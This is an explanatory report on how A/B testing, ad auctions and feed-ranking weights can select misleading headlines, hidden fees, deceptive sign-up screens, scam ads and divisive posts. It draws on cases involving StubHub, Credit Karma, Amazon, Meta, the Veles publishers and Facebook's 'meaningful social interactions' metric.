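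Writers can't easily learn from general advice which headlines will win. Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, tested a wide range of language cues on thousands of Upworthy experiments. The cues that earlier research and industry advice had identified did affect clicks, but that advice was often unreliable about whether a cue would increase or reduce them. So a newsroom that copied a winning headline could easily copy the wrong feature.

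A headline style that works at first may lose its effect. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later headlines got fewer clicks. They estimate that, other things being equal, a headline one standard deviation later in the period had about 27 percent lower odds of a click, a far bigger difference than any of the wording effects. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new, though changes in the site's layout or audience could also have contributed. New Neuromarketing's *You Won't Believe This!* summarizes a 2022 study by Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn in which clickbait made people suspect manipulation, which made them less willing to share the article.

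Headline tests at the *Washington Post* tended to favor simpler headlines, with more common words and an easier structure, which aren't necessarily misleading. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) analyzed all 7,371 headline experiments, involving 19,926 headlines, that the newspaper ran between March 2021 and December 2022 and didn't cancel. The newspaper's testing software, from Chartbeat, picked a winner once it reached 95 percent confidence and otherwise chose the leader after 20 minutes. In an example from ScienceBlog's *Simple headlines attract more online news readers*, "Meghan and Harry are talking to Oprah", followed by a promise to explain why they shouldn't say too much, beat a jokier version about "spilling royal tea".

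Simpler headlines had a small advantage. The difference in simplicity between the simplest and most complex headlines in a test had a correlation of 0.055 with the difference in their click-through rates. In Upworthy's tests, the correlation was 0.022. Misleadingness could be more closely related to clicks than simplicity is, but if its correlation were also 0.055, the winner of four headlines would on average be only about 0.06 standard deviations more misleading than the average headline in its test.

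In a survey experiment by the same researchers, ordinary readers preferred the simpler headlines, but professional writers, including journalists, did not. Testing can therefore push a newsroom toward headlines its staff wouldn't have picked. The *Post* data don't show whether testing changed how the paper's journalists wrote.

### What readers believed

The closest evidence on false beliefs comes from an experiment with paid writers. Serra-Garcia (2026), in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, hired 149 freelancers to summarize scientific papers on topics such as cancer, sleep and vaccines. Each summary had a headline and about three sentences. One group of writers could earn a $5 bonus if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, a second group if a reader clicked to learn more, and a third if a reader thought the summary would be widely shared.

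Writers with an incentive to attract clicks left more of the research out of their summaries, especially the methods, and added material to make it feel relevant to the reader, but they did not make more false statements about it. Click rates rose from 20 to 25 percent. People who clicked got the full research materials and ended up knowing more. But people who saw only these summaries scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on questions about the research than people who read summaries written to inform.

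Some of them also came away with false impressions. They were more likely to think that a study's participants represented the American population, and that doctors officially recommended what the research seemed to imply, although in four of five cases the findings were only suggestive. So summaries can mislead people by omitting information, even when they contain no more false statements, and most of the people they mislead never click. A newsroom that checked only whether its headlines were literally true, or whether the people who clicked were satisfied, would miss these false impressions.

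The experiment shows how writers respond when they know they will be paid for clicks. Nobody tested several summaries of the same paper against one another and kept the winner, so the experiment doesn't show what blind selection does. Serra-Garcia notes that professionals hired to explain science may distort it less than people posting on their own accounts.

The Upworthy archive has most of what researchers would need to estimate r with a reader survey, because it keeps the losing headlines and marks the ones editors chose. A few hundred tests from outside the faulty months would give a rough estimate, although the archive doesn't include the images that appeared beside the headlines. The rejected drafts could show whether editors were weeding out or favoring misleading headlines before readers could click on them.

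## How did tests lead to deceptive screens and prices?

Companies test screens and prices in much the same way as headlines, and a team that judges its designs only by such tests can build a dark pattern without meaning to. Suppose a search engine shrinks the "Sponsored" label on its advertisements and the click-through rate goes up. Some of the extra clicks probably come from people who mistook an ad for an ordinary result. Those clicks appear within hours, but if people lose trust in the search engine, the loss will take months to appear, and by then nobody is likely to blame the label.

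Something like this may have happened at Google. In January 2020, the company redesigned its desktop search results so that ads had a small black "Ad" label where ordinary results had the website's icon. Users complained that they could hardly tell ads from ordinary results, and Google soon rolled the change back. The design presumably brought in more clicks on ads, but outsiders can't tell whether Google's designers understood why without seeing its test results and internal messages, so the case can't be classified by intent.

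Tests can also refine a deception that a company has already chosen. For example, a shop that puts a fake countdown on its offers can use an A/B test to decide whether the clock should start at five minutes or fifteen, so that shoppers hurry but don't panic. The shop intends the deception, and the test only makes it more effective. To grade a case, an investigator therefore needs to know where the winning variant came from and how people at the company interpreted its success.

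### StubHub's test of hidden fees

The best public evidence comes from StubHub, an American website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events. Sellers set a list price, and StubHub adds a buyer fee, which in 2015 was about 15 percent plus any shipping. Until January 2014, StubHub used drip pricing, in which the fee appears only at checkout. It then switched to all-in pricing, which includes the fee in the price shoppers see from the start.

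Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analyzed StubHub's test of a return to drip pricing between August 19 and August 31, 2015. StubHub's software randomly assigned half of American visitors to keep seeing all-in prices, with prominent notices that these included all charges. The other half saw only list prices until they had picked a ticket and reached the order review page. A seat that cost $115 in total first appeared to them at $100.

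Several million people took part. Two faults in the randomization showed hidden fees to everyone who logged in during the first 30 minutes and to too many users of one combination of browser and operating system. The researchers left both groups out of their main analysis, which kept about two-thirds of the site's visitors, and found much the same results when they included them.

Visitors who didn't see the fee until checkout spent 20.6 percent more than those who saw it earlier. They were 14.1 percent more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5.4 percent more per person because they chose better seats. Hiding a 15 percent fee takes $15 off the displayed price of a $100 ticket and $45 off a $300 one, which makes expensive seats look especially cheap. The researchers attribute at least 28 percent of the extra revenue to these upgrades. The true share is probably higher,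 because the additional buyers drawn in by hidden fees likely chose cheaper seats, which lowered the average spent per buyer.

### Were the buyers confused?

StubHub also recorded where visitors gave up, which suggests that some had a false belief about the price. Higher spending alone doesn't prove this. Of the visitors who saw a list of tickets without fees, 28.0 percent clicked on one, compared with 23.6 percent of those who saw all-in prices. But after reaching the review page, only 18.5 percent of the hidden-fee group went on to buy, compared with 33.4 percent of the all-in group. Many in the hidden-fee group apparently learned the real price on that page and left. StubHub still sold more tickets with hidden fees, because the extra people who started a purchase outnumbered the extra people who abandoned one.

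A shopper with $100 to spend who finds that her ticket costs $115 could go back and choose one listed at $87, which is about $100 with the fee. Fewer than a quarter of the hidden-fee group went back in this way, but shoppers in that group were twice as likely as those in the all-in group to open three or more listings. Some were probably still trying to find out what each ticket would cost, since they had to repeat the same steps to see each total.

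If the gain came only from surprise, it should have vanished among people who knew the site. Blake and colleagues split visitors by how often they had come before:

| Earlier visits | Share of visitors | Extra spending with hidden fees | Extra likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 27% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 or more | 6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |

The effect was smaller among the most frequent visitors but still large, and the difference in spending could be due to chance. These visitors may have expected a fee without knowing its size. They may also have known the rate but not bothered to calculate the fee for every seat. In that case they weren't misled, and the hidden fee was a dark pattern that worked by making prices tedious to compare.

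Experience with hidden fees doesn't seem to have made buyers much more careful. After the test, StubHub moved all its users to hidden fees. Over the next three months, customers who had already bought tickets that way during the test spent about as much as those seeing the fee at checkout for the first time.

People who bought under hidden fees were 3.3 percent less likely than other buyers to abandon StubHub over the following 12 months, which counts against the idea that they felt cheated. The researchers advise caution, because a first purchase also teaches people that a site is quick and reliable. Among people who had logged in before the test began, the gap shrank to 0.65 percent, which could easily be noise. But even if the true difference was zero, a company that used customer departures as a guardrail metric, and tracked them for a whole year, would have seen no reason to reject hidden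 fees.

Hiding fees doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter, in which a large German cinema hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. Among more than 34,000 customers, hiding the surcharge led more people to begin a purchase, but more also dropped out when they saw the full price, and the two effects canceled out. An A/B test of sales there would have given the cinema no reason to hide the surcharge.

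### The switch and the sellers

On September 1, 2015, the day after the test ended, StubHub hid its fees across the whole site. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported on August 31 that StubHub was giving up all-in pricing, so the company had decided before the test ended. It may have acted on early results, or may already have favored the change.

StubHub also faced pressure from competitors. Its test compared two groups of people on StubHub, but customers also compare websites. If a rival hides its fees, a seat that costs $115 on both sites appears to cost $100 on the rival's. According to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, StubHub dropped all-in pricing because it put the company at a disadvantage against competitors who didn't show the full price. One such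 competitor was Ticketmaster, whose owner, Live Nation, is accused of hiding fees until checkout from 2015 to May 2025 in the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Announces Live Nation Will Pay $9.9 Million*. Competition therefore favored hidden fees too, and would have done so even if StubHub had never run a test.

StubHub's sellers didn't control how it displayed prices, but they adapted to the change. Under all-in pricing, a seller who wanted shoppers to see $100 had to list a ticket at about $87. After the switch, she could list it at $100, and the share of new or edited listings with a round list price rose by about 5 percentage points. Front-row seats also became more common relative to seats at the back, which would make sense if sellers noticed that buyers had become more willing to pay for them. Both findings are before-and-after comparisons, and the football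 season began on September 10, so the switch may not explain all of the change. But they suggest that a misleading display can change what sellers offer, even when the sellers aren't trying to mislead anyone.

### What did StubHub know?

StubHub already knew about hidden fees before its 2015 test, having used them until 2014 and tested them in 2012. In the 2012 experiment, it showed all-in prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches and hid the fee, then about 10 percent, for the rest. Shoppers were 12 or 13 percent less likely to buy tickets to the matches with all-in prices. This is weaker evidence than the 2015 result, because chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 8 percent of the time, and shoppers could have switched from an all-in match to one that looked cheaper. Still, anyone at StubHub who had read the 2012 result had reason to expect all-in prices to reduce its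 sales, and the company adopted them anyway for a while, starting in 2014.

It is harder to establish what StubHub's managers understood in August 2015. They must have seen that revenue rose. StubHub's data also showed people leaving at checkout, but the published analysis came out five years later and doesn't identify who at the company had looked at those figures at the time.

The evidence is clearer for later years. In 2022 the FTC began work on a rule requiring sellers of event tickets to show the total price wherever they show any price. StubHub sent two comments in support. One of them, which the FTC quotes, called for a federal rule to "achieve transparency and eliminate consumer confusion." StubHub was hiding its own fees when it wrote this, so it knew by then that its own display confused people. It wanted every ticket seller to have to change at once, which is reasonable given its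 experience in 2014 and 2015 and explains why it kept the misleading display.

The District of Columbia sued StubHub in the summer of 2024. Its attorney general, Brian Schwalb, told NBC Washington that drip pricing was "an intentional, deceptive practice by StubHub." StubHub replied that its website was "consistent with the law, our competitors' practices, and the broader e-commerce sector" (Fox 5 DC, *DC sues StubHub claiming inflated ticket prices, deceptive fees*). In that statement, StubHub disputed that the design was illegal but didn't deny choosing it on purpose or knowing what it did to shoppers. StubHub (2026) told investors in May 2026 that the case was still open. It maintained that its practices were lawful, but it had raised the amount set aside for a probable loss from $1.8 million to $8.0 million. Pennsylvania is pursuing a similar case, which a court there refused to dismiss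 in January 2026.

The federal case concerns only three days. The FTC's rule took effect on May 12, 2025, and the National Football League published its schedule on May 14, which brings StubHub some of its heaviest traffic of the year. According to the FTC's complaint, StubHub planned internally to phase in all-in prices after the deadline, with football tickets last. On May 14, a shopper looking at a game between the Philadelphia Eagles and the Dallas Cowboys saw a ticket for $236, and the checkout page added a $59 fee, or 25 percent. That page listed the ticket, fee and tax separately, without a total.

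The FTC also quotes a StubHub document from the following month, in which staff looked back on the change. They wrote that sales trends had risen at first because competitors had switched to all-in prices while StubHub had not, and they predicted that StubHub would now lose sales because "Lowest lead-in price wins." The lead-in price is the one shoppers see first. The document shows that people at StubHub understood how the display worked, although they wrote it after the three days in question.

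In the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC's chairman described the complaint as alleging that executives had decided the advantage from misleading consumers outweighed the risk of getting caught. That goes further than the evidence in the complaint, which alleges a deliberate delay and a known advantage but quotes nobody weighing that risk. Ferguson also reports that StubHub corrected its prices the day after FTC staff sent a warning letter.

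StubHub settled with the FTC in April 2026. Under the order the FTC announced, StubHub will pay $10 million for refunds to people who bought tickets from May 12 through May 14, 2025, and must show total prices more prominently than any other price. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay $10 million for failing to disclose full price* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *StubHub reaches settlement to refund $10 million to customers over 'deceptive' pricing* said that StubHub disagreed with the FTC's view and that the settlement covered "a limited number of transactions."

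StubHub's long use of hidden fees is best graded as knowing retention, at least from when it commented on the federal rule. The three days in May 2025 would be intended deception if the FTC is right that StubHub delayed its new prices to profit from the old ones. No court has ruled on that claim.

### "Pre-approved" at Credit Karma

Credit Karma shows people their credit scores and earns money by recommending credit cards and loans. In 2022 the FTC accused it of telling users they were "pre-approved" for offers before the lender had decided. Almost a third of those who applied for some of these offers were refused. They lost time applying, and the lender's credit check could lower their scores.

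Credit Karma had run an A/B test comparing "pre-approved" with a message telling users that they had "excellent" odds, and more people clicked on "pre-approved". As with the Elm Street headlines, the clicks alone didn't show why. "Pre-approved" is shorter and more familiar, which might account for part of its lead. But it also implies that approval is certain, which was false for almost one applicant in three.

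A newspaper editor may honestly misunderstand a council's vote, but Credit Karma's staff are less likely to have believed that lenders had already approved everyone, because the company's business depended on knowing how lenders treated the people it sent them. The FTC alleged that Credit Karma knew from its tests that the phrase "pre-approved" gave people false certainty. The company disputed the allegations but accepted an order to pay $3 million and stop making such claims.

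If the FTC's account is accurate, the company at least kept "pre-approved" knowing that it misled people. Whether the company meant to deceive them from the start depends on why someone first proposed the phrase. A marketer might have borrowed it from the credit card industry, where it is common, without thinking about applicants who would be refused, and the company might have learned of the problem only when those applicants complained. The click result can't show whether the deception was intended, because the phrase would have drawn more clicks either way.

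### Accidental sign-ups for Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and other services. The agency alleged that Amazon's checkout screens had enrolled millions of people who didn't realize they were joining. Members who wanted to leave faced a four-page cancellation process, which Amazon's staff called "Iliad" after Homer's long poem. The sign-up screens are a better example of misleading content than the cancellation process, which was mainly an obstruction. People who pressed a button to get free delivery could start a subscription without knowing it.

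According to the FTC, employees had known about the accidental sign-ups for years. Amazon tried clearer screens, which reduced these sign-ups, but then undid the changes because it was losing subscribers. Amazon denied the accusations and said that it made joining and leaving Prime clear and simple.

Sign-ups can drop for two reasons after a screen becomes clearer. Some of the missing subscribers would have joined by mistake, and it is good that they didn't. Others might have wanted Prime but found the new screen fussier or the extra text off-putting. To separate the two groups, Amazon could have asked new members a week later whether they knew they had joined, or checked how many on each version ever used the benefits. A manager who restored the old screen without finding out was accepting that some people would join by accident in order to keep those who wanted to join.

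On September 17, 2025, the federal judge in the case, John Chun, ruled that Amazon had broken a law on online subscriptions by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The ruling was based on what the screens showed and in what order, so it didn't establish what Amazon's managers intended. The company settled the following week, just after the trial began, for a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing.

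The FTC alleges that Amazon had a clearer Prime screen, saw that it prevented mistakes, and took it down. If so, Amazon knowingly went back to a screen that led to more mistakes. That makes the case more revealing than StubHub's, since StubHub went back to hidden fees partly because its rivals used them. If Amazon's managers restored the old screen *because* it caught people by mistake, that would be intended deception.

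### Why are there so few accidents on record?

None of these four is a clear case of unnoticed selection. Google's ad labels might be one, but the evidence needed to settle the question is not public. At Credit Karma and Amazon, the misleading wording may have won its first tests before anyone understood why, but the public evidence is mostly about what people did after they understood.

Unnoticed selection may be more common than these cases suggest. Three of the four are known mainly because a regulator sued, and regulators are more likely to sue when they find an email or test report that describes the problem. No such record exists if nobody noticed that the winning screen misled people. Even when the law doesn't require proof of intent, an agency with a limited budget has good reason to sue the defendant who looks worst.

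Suppose that companies' tests produce 100 misleading winners, of which 90 go unnoticed and 10 are kept knowingly. If regulators sue over 1 percent of the unnoticed ones and 20 percent of those kept knowingly, about 69 percent of the lawsuits will involve winners that companies knew were misleading. These figures are invented, but any similar gap in the chance of a lawsuit would give readers of the court records a badly distorted picture.

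Timing also skews court records toward companies that knew about the problem. A regulator usually gets involved after customers have complained, and a company that has received thousands of complaints can hardly be unaware of the problem. Companies that correct an accidentally misleading screen or price after the first few complaints leave no court record, so the accidents that do lead to lawsuits are ones the company had knowingly let continue.

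To measure how often tests select misleading screens without anyone noticing, researchers would need records of ordinary tests in which nothing seemed wrong, including both the winning and the losing screens. Companies have least reason to publish these records. With them, researchers could show each version to new users and ask what they thought they were agreeing to or how much they expected to pay. StubHub's data came close because it recorded what people did when they saw the real price. With most misleading screens, users never see the real terms, or they learn them weeks later from a bank statement, after the test has ended.

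## Do ad delivery systems favor misleading ads?

StubHub, Credit Karma and Amazon all designed the screens they showed. On a social network, outside advertisers write the ads and the network's software determines who sees them.

Each time an ad space opens in someone's feed, the software auctions it. On Instagram, the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which depends on the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and the ad's quality. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website. The quality score depends on how people react to the ad, including whether they hide it, and on faults such as sensational language. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists similar factors: bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

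Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the formula for Facebook's auction as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

Instagram names the same three factors but doesn't publish the exact formula. An advertiser who pays per click pays nothing when people ignore the ad, so the network can expect to earn roughly the bid times the action rate each time it shows the ad.

### A false ad against an honest one

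Suppose a physiotherapy clinic advertises "Exercises that can ease knee pain" and bids $2.00 per click. A pill seller bids $1.20 for "Arthritis cured in seven days", which he knows is false. The software predicts that 1 percent of people will click on the clinic's ad and 3 percent on the pill seller's, so the expected revenue per thousand showings is $20 from the clinic and $36 from the pill seller. The quality term then adds $5 to the clinic's score and subtracts $5 from the pill seller's, because some people hide his ad. The false ad still wins, $31 to $25, even though the clinic bid two-thirds more per click.

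The clinic would win only if it bid more than $2.60 or the network widened the quality gap from $10 to more than $16. Instagram tells users that clickbait doesn't improve an ad's performance, but under this formula that is true only if the quality penalty outweighs the extra responses. A penalty for sensational language may also miss a false promise in sober wording, and people who believe an ad have no reason to hide it. They may complain after the pills fail, when the ad has already been running for weeks.

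The prediction is also specific to each person. Suppose one person in ten has bad knees and badly wants a cure. These people click on the pill ad 12 percent of the time and on the clinic's ad 3 percent of the time. Everyone else clicks on them 2 percent and about 0.8 percent of the time, which gives the same averages as before. Once the software has seen enough clicks to tell the two groups apart, the auctions come out differently:

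| Who is looking | Clinic's score | Pill seller's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before the software learns | 25 | 31 | Pill seller |
| People with bad knees | 65 | 139 | Pill seller |
| Everyone else | 21 | 19 | Clinic |

The false ad now reaches only a tenth of the audience, but these are the people most likely to buy the pills. The clinic, which could have helped them, has little chance of outbidding the seller to reach them.

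The pill seller intends to deceive, but the delivery system does not represent his claim as true or false and would find patients for the clinic in the same way. It also learns from purchases, and a purchase from a false ad usually means that someone believed it. This is approval gaming by blind selection, at least until someone at the network notices it.

### What Meta's staff knew

People at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, noticed that its users were seeing many scam ads, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints his articles. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Some of those ads may not have misled anyone, since an ad for an illegal casino can be accurate.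 Counting only "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud, Meta's staff estimated that users saw 15 billion a day and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company banned advertisers only when that estimate was at least 95 percent. If the estimates are accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90 percent are frauds, and all 100 can keep advertising. A high threshold is defensible because a mistaken ban can badly hurt a small business. But a company that sets the threshold at 95 percent knows that most of the advertisers just below it are frauds, even if it can't tell which ones.

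Meta charged these suspected scammers more to win auctions, using what it called "penalty bids". Its formula isn't public, but suppose the network counts only half of the pill seller's bid. His score falls from 31 to 13 and he loses to the clinic. To win, he would have to bid more than $2.00 instead of more than $1.00. A seller who makes $1.50 from each click would drop out, while one who makes $3.00 would pay. So this kind of penalty reduces the number of scams, but the surviving scams will tend to be those that take the most money from each victim. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly. The fall in revenue is evidence against the idea that Meta introduced the penalty to make money.

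The documents also confirm the effect in the knee-pain example. Meta's staff wrote that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match ads to users' interests. This doesn't require anyone to decide to target gullible people. The documents Reuters describes don't show how scam ads fare against honest ads with the same bid, so we can't tell from them whether the auction as a whole favors deception.

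A second unplanned effect appeared after Taiwan ordered large platforms in 2024 to verify the identity of all advertisers. Meta found that such rules immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29 percent in the countries that had them. But many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when they could no longer advertise in Taiwan, the delivery system showed their ads more often elsewhere. In March 2025 Meta staff wrote that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted" to other countries and that the harm would also move there.

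### Why Meta kept the ads

Meta's staff expected that verifying every advertiser in the world would reduce scams. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion and that Meta could lose up to 4.8 percent of its revenue by turning away advertisers. Policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, but the announcement was postponed and then cancelled. The only reason given in the documents is that the leadership changed its mind. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside stronger measures.

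Meta also limited how much revenue it would lose to the work of the staff who vetted advertisers. According to a February document, their actions in the first half of 2025 could not cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or about $135 million, including revenue lost when they blocked honest ads by mistake. That was about 4 percent of the $3.5 billion that Meta was earning every six months from scam ads it thought carried a higher legal risk. Unlike the usual guardrail metric, this one protected revenue from a change that would have helped users. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

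The clearest case of knowingly keeping banned ads involves Meta's advertisers in China. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19 to 9 percent. Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. In May 2025, staff sampled ads from 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of banned ads in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the big agencies that controlled the accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high", and their team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million. Stone told Reuters that these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. The sample included gambling and weapons ads as well as scams, but the people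 involved can't have thought the ads were harmless.

The same stream of ads involves all three levels of intent. The scammers intended to deceive. When the delivery system first began showing more scam ads to people who clicked on them, it was probably unnoticed selection. It became knowing retention when staff documented this and the company left the system running. For the rerouting out of Taiwan, that had happened by March 2025. Meta was trying to reduce scam ads at the same time. It planned to lower the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 5.8 percent in 2027, which means it had decided how much of this revenue to keep each year.

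### Meta's reply and the lawsuits

Stone said that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10 percent projection "rough and overly-inclusive" because it had counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give the corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. This is encouraging, though it counts only the scams that people recognized and reported. Meta later said that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone complained, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*. That number can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which counts each time an ad is shown, because a single ad may appear thousands of times.

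Outside measures of the problem can mislead too. Japanese regulators used to check on Meta by searching its public ad library for obvious scams. Reuters reports that Meta's staff worked out which words people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. As Stone pointed out, this did remove those ads from Facebook and Instagram. But it also made the regulators' searches a less reliable guide to the ads nobody had searched for, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

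In June 2025, before any of this became public, 42 attorneys general sent Meta a letter about fake investment ads. They asked Meta to have people review such ads before running them, and to stop running investment ads altogether if it couldn't control the scams (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Users*, 2025).

The lawsuits against Meta came after the Reuters articles. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, followed by the Consumer Federation of America, a group of consumer organizations, in April 2026 and California's Santa Clara County in May. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue, according to Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*. Meta denies the claims.

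Some of the lawsuits concern how Meta delivers ads as well as its lax policing of them. CNA's *California county sues Meta over scam ads* reports Santa Clara's allegation that Meta targeted scam ads at people who had clicked on similar ones. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports that three users who sued over cryptocurrency scams go further, claiming that Meta helped create, place and target the ads. A test by Horwitz gives some support to the claim about creating ads. He bought ads promising an implausible 10 percent weekly return, and Meta's software offered to write ten alternatives and spend his budget on whichever performed best.

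Santa Clara also alleges that Meta can raise or lower the volume of scam ads to hit revenue targets. If Meta has done so, it chose to show people ads because they were profitable scams, which is much closer to intended deception than to knowing retention. But the county makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning it believes the claim but hasn't directly confirmed it, and the documents Reuters described don't establish it.

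A main dispute is over Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation argues that the law doesn't give Meta sweeping immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). The more Meta's delivery system and writing tools contribute to a scam, the harder it is for Meta to describe the ad as somebody else's content.

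In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the Commission found millions of deceptive ads that had been shown billions of times, and evidence that the risk from such ads had barely changed over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. They could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, a maximum of more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.

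In March 2026, Meta extended advertiser verification and began blocking financial ads that send people to private messages, where scammers often persuade their targets, according to TradingPedia's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Scam Ad Profits* (2026). Meta wants verified advertisers to supply 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 55 percent in 2024. Verification makes it harder for a banned scammer to return under a new name, but it doesn't change the auction, so a verified advertiser who exaggerates would still gain from a higher predicted response.

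### The Macedonian publishers

Advertising can also reward misleading content when the ads themselves are honest. In November 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that people in Veles, a town of about 45,000 in what is now North Macedonia, were running at least 140 websites about American politics. The publishers, many of them teenagers or students, posted links on Facebook and earned money from the ads visitors saw on their sites. Several said they didn't care who won the election. Some had tried stories for left-wing readers, including supporters of Bernie Sanders, but found that nothing spread on Facebook as well as stories supporting Donald Trump.

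The publishers wrote few of the stories themselves. They took most of them from fringe and right-wing American sites, which gave them a large supply of variants at almost no cost. They kept the kinds of story that people shared and dropped the rest. One of their most successful stories claimed that Hillary Clinton had said in 2013 that she would like to see people like Trump run for office. It drew about 480,000 shares, reactions and comments in a week.

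The publishers chose stories by trial and error, based on how Facebook users responded. This explains why publishers who began with no preference ended up with sites supporting Trump, which few of them had planned. The falsehoods were not necessarily accidental, however. One student, who kept false stories because they made money, told BuzzFeed that he knew the information was false and misleading, and that the rule was to use whatever people clicked on. A publisher who copied a story without checking it is harder to classify, since he may have had no opinion on whether it was true. Anyone who made up a story to attract clicks intended to deceive, whatever he thought of Trump.

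Political aims may also have been more common than they first appeared. In 2018 BuzzFeed News and its reporting partners found that a Macedonian lawyer who had helped launch the trade had worked with American conservative writers. The teenagers who copied successful sites could have been motivated by money while some of the people they copied had political goals.

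## Did feed ranking favor false and divisive posts?

The publishers in Veles kept whatever spread on Facebook, and that depended partly on how its News Feed ranked posts. Facebook scores posts much as X does, with a weighted sum of predicted reactions. It doesn't publish the weights, but in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress internal documents that show some of them and what staff thought their effects were.

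Critics say that this kind of ranking favors bad posts, but "bad" can mean divisive, false, or unwanted. Divisive posts express or stir up hostility between groups, and unwanted posts are ones that users say they would rather not see. A post can have one of these traits without the others. For example, an accurate report of a politician's insult may be divisive, and a false rumor about a cancer cure may offend nobody and please many of its readers. Most studies measure only one or two of these traits, and few measure whether posts are true.

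### How one weight changes the order

Suppose software is ranking two posts about the Elm Street pool for someone's feed. The accurate post says the council will study the pool's future, and the software predicts a 12 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of an angry emoji. The false post says the pool is closing, and the software predicts a 4 percent chance of each reaction. A like is worth 1 point. The weights for anger below are the ones Facebook used, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

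| Weight of an angry reaction | Accurate post | False post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (from 2017) | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 4 (from 2018) | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 (2020) | 0.135 | 0.10 |
| 0 (from September 2020) | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The false post ranks first whenever the anger weight is above about 2.7. But lowering that weight may not be enough if another weight also favors the false post. Until 2020, even a comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes. If the false post also had a 1 percent chance of a comment and the accurate post had none, the false post would gain 0.15 and rank first again, even with the anger weight at zero.

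### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favor interaction between friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of videos, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive that the company publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The two motives are compatible. An employee argued in an internal training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

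The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It came up with the plan quickly in December 2017 and launched it early the next year, according to KEYT, a California television station. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a significant comment for 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

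The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends and relatives more trustworthy and meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

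Publishers noticed that divisive posts were doing well. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Peretti also had a business reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year.

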